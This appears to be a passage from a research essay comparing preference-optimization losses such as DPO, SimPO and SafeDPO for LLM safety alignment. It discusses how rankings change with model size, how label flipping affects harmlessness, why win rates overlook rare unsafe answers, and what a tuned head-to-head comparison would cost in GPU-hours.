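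Li later discovered that a software error had made some training runs identical regardless of seed. Reruns of several methods confirmed the rankings, but the rankings differed between model sizes. SimPO was well below DPO at 1.5 billion parameters and 2 points above it at 7 billion. A safety method's lead over DPO on one 7B model could also change with model size.

### Why safety may be different

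These studies mostly vary the loss function and keep the labels fixed. SafeDPO also changes which answer the model learns to prefer. In the SafeDPO experiments, swapping the labels within pairs instead of dropping the pairs raised the harmless ratio by 35 points at the same margin. This effect wouldn't show up in a comparison of loss functions on fixed labels.

The goal also differs, because making the better answer relatively more likely is often enough for an ordinary question, while a dangerous request needs a safe answer nearly every time. Zhao and colleagues, in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, show that DPO does less to raise the safe answer's probability as that answer becomes more likely relative to the harmful one. Their own loss keeps raising it with constant strength. The problem with DPO depends partly on tuning, since β controls how soon its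 effect weakens.

Win rates on general instructions are also insensitive to rare failures. Cutting unsafe answers from 5% to 1% changes four answers in a hundred, which would barely move a win rate, but it removes four fifths of the harm if the remaining unsafe answers are as severe as those removed. Two loss functions could score the same on AlpacaEval and differ greatly in safety. Dr. DPO's large lead over DPO on the same unflipped labels may be an example, although that DPO baseline was untuned.

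In Li's experiments, five methods differed by 19.3 points on the kind of problem used in training, but by only 0.54 points on harder mathematics and 0.47 points on general reasoning. A lead on the PKU test prompts, which resemble the training prompts, could likewise shrink on other dangerous requests.

A direct test would need only about 37.5 GPU-hours, assuming DPO and SafeDPO take about as long to run as BSO, which took about 45 minutes on a single H200 GPU with Llama 3.2 3B. Trying 20 combinations of β and learning rate for each method would take 30 GPU-hours, and five further runs of each method's best combination would take 7.5. Short trial runs could reduce the total, because Mahadik and colleagues found that rankings after 30% of training correlated with the final ones at 0.63 to 0.90. Those rankings were for general ability, so a safety search would need harm and over-refusal scores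 at each checkpoint.
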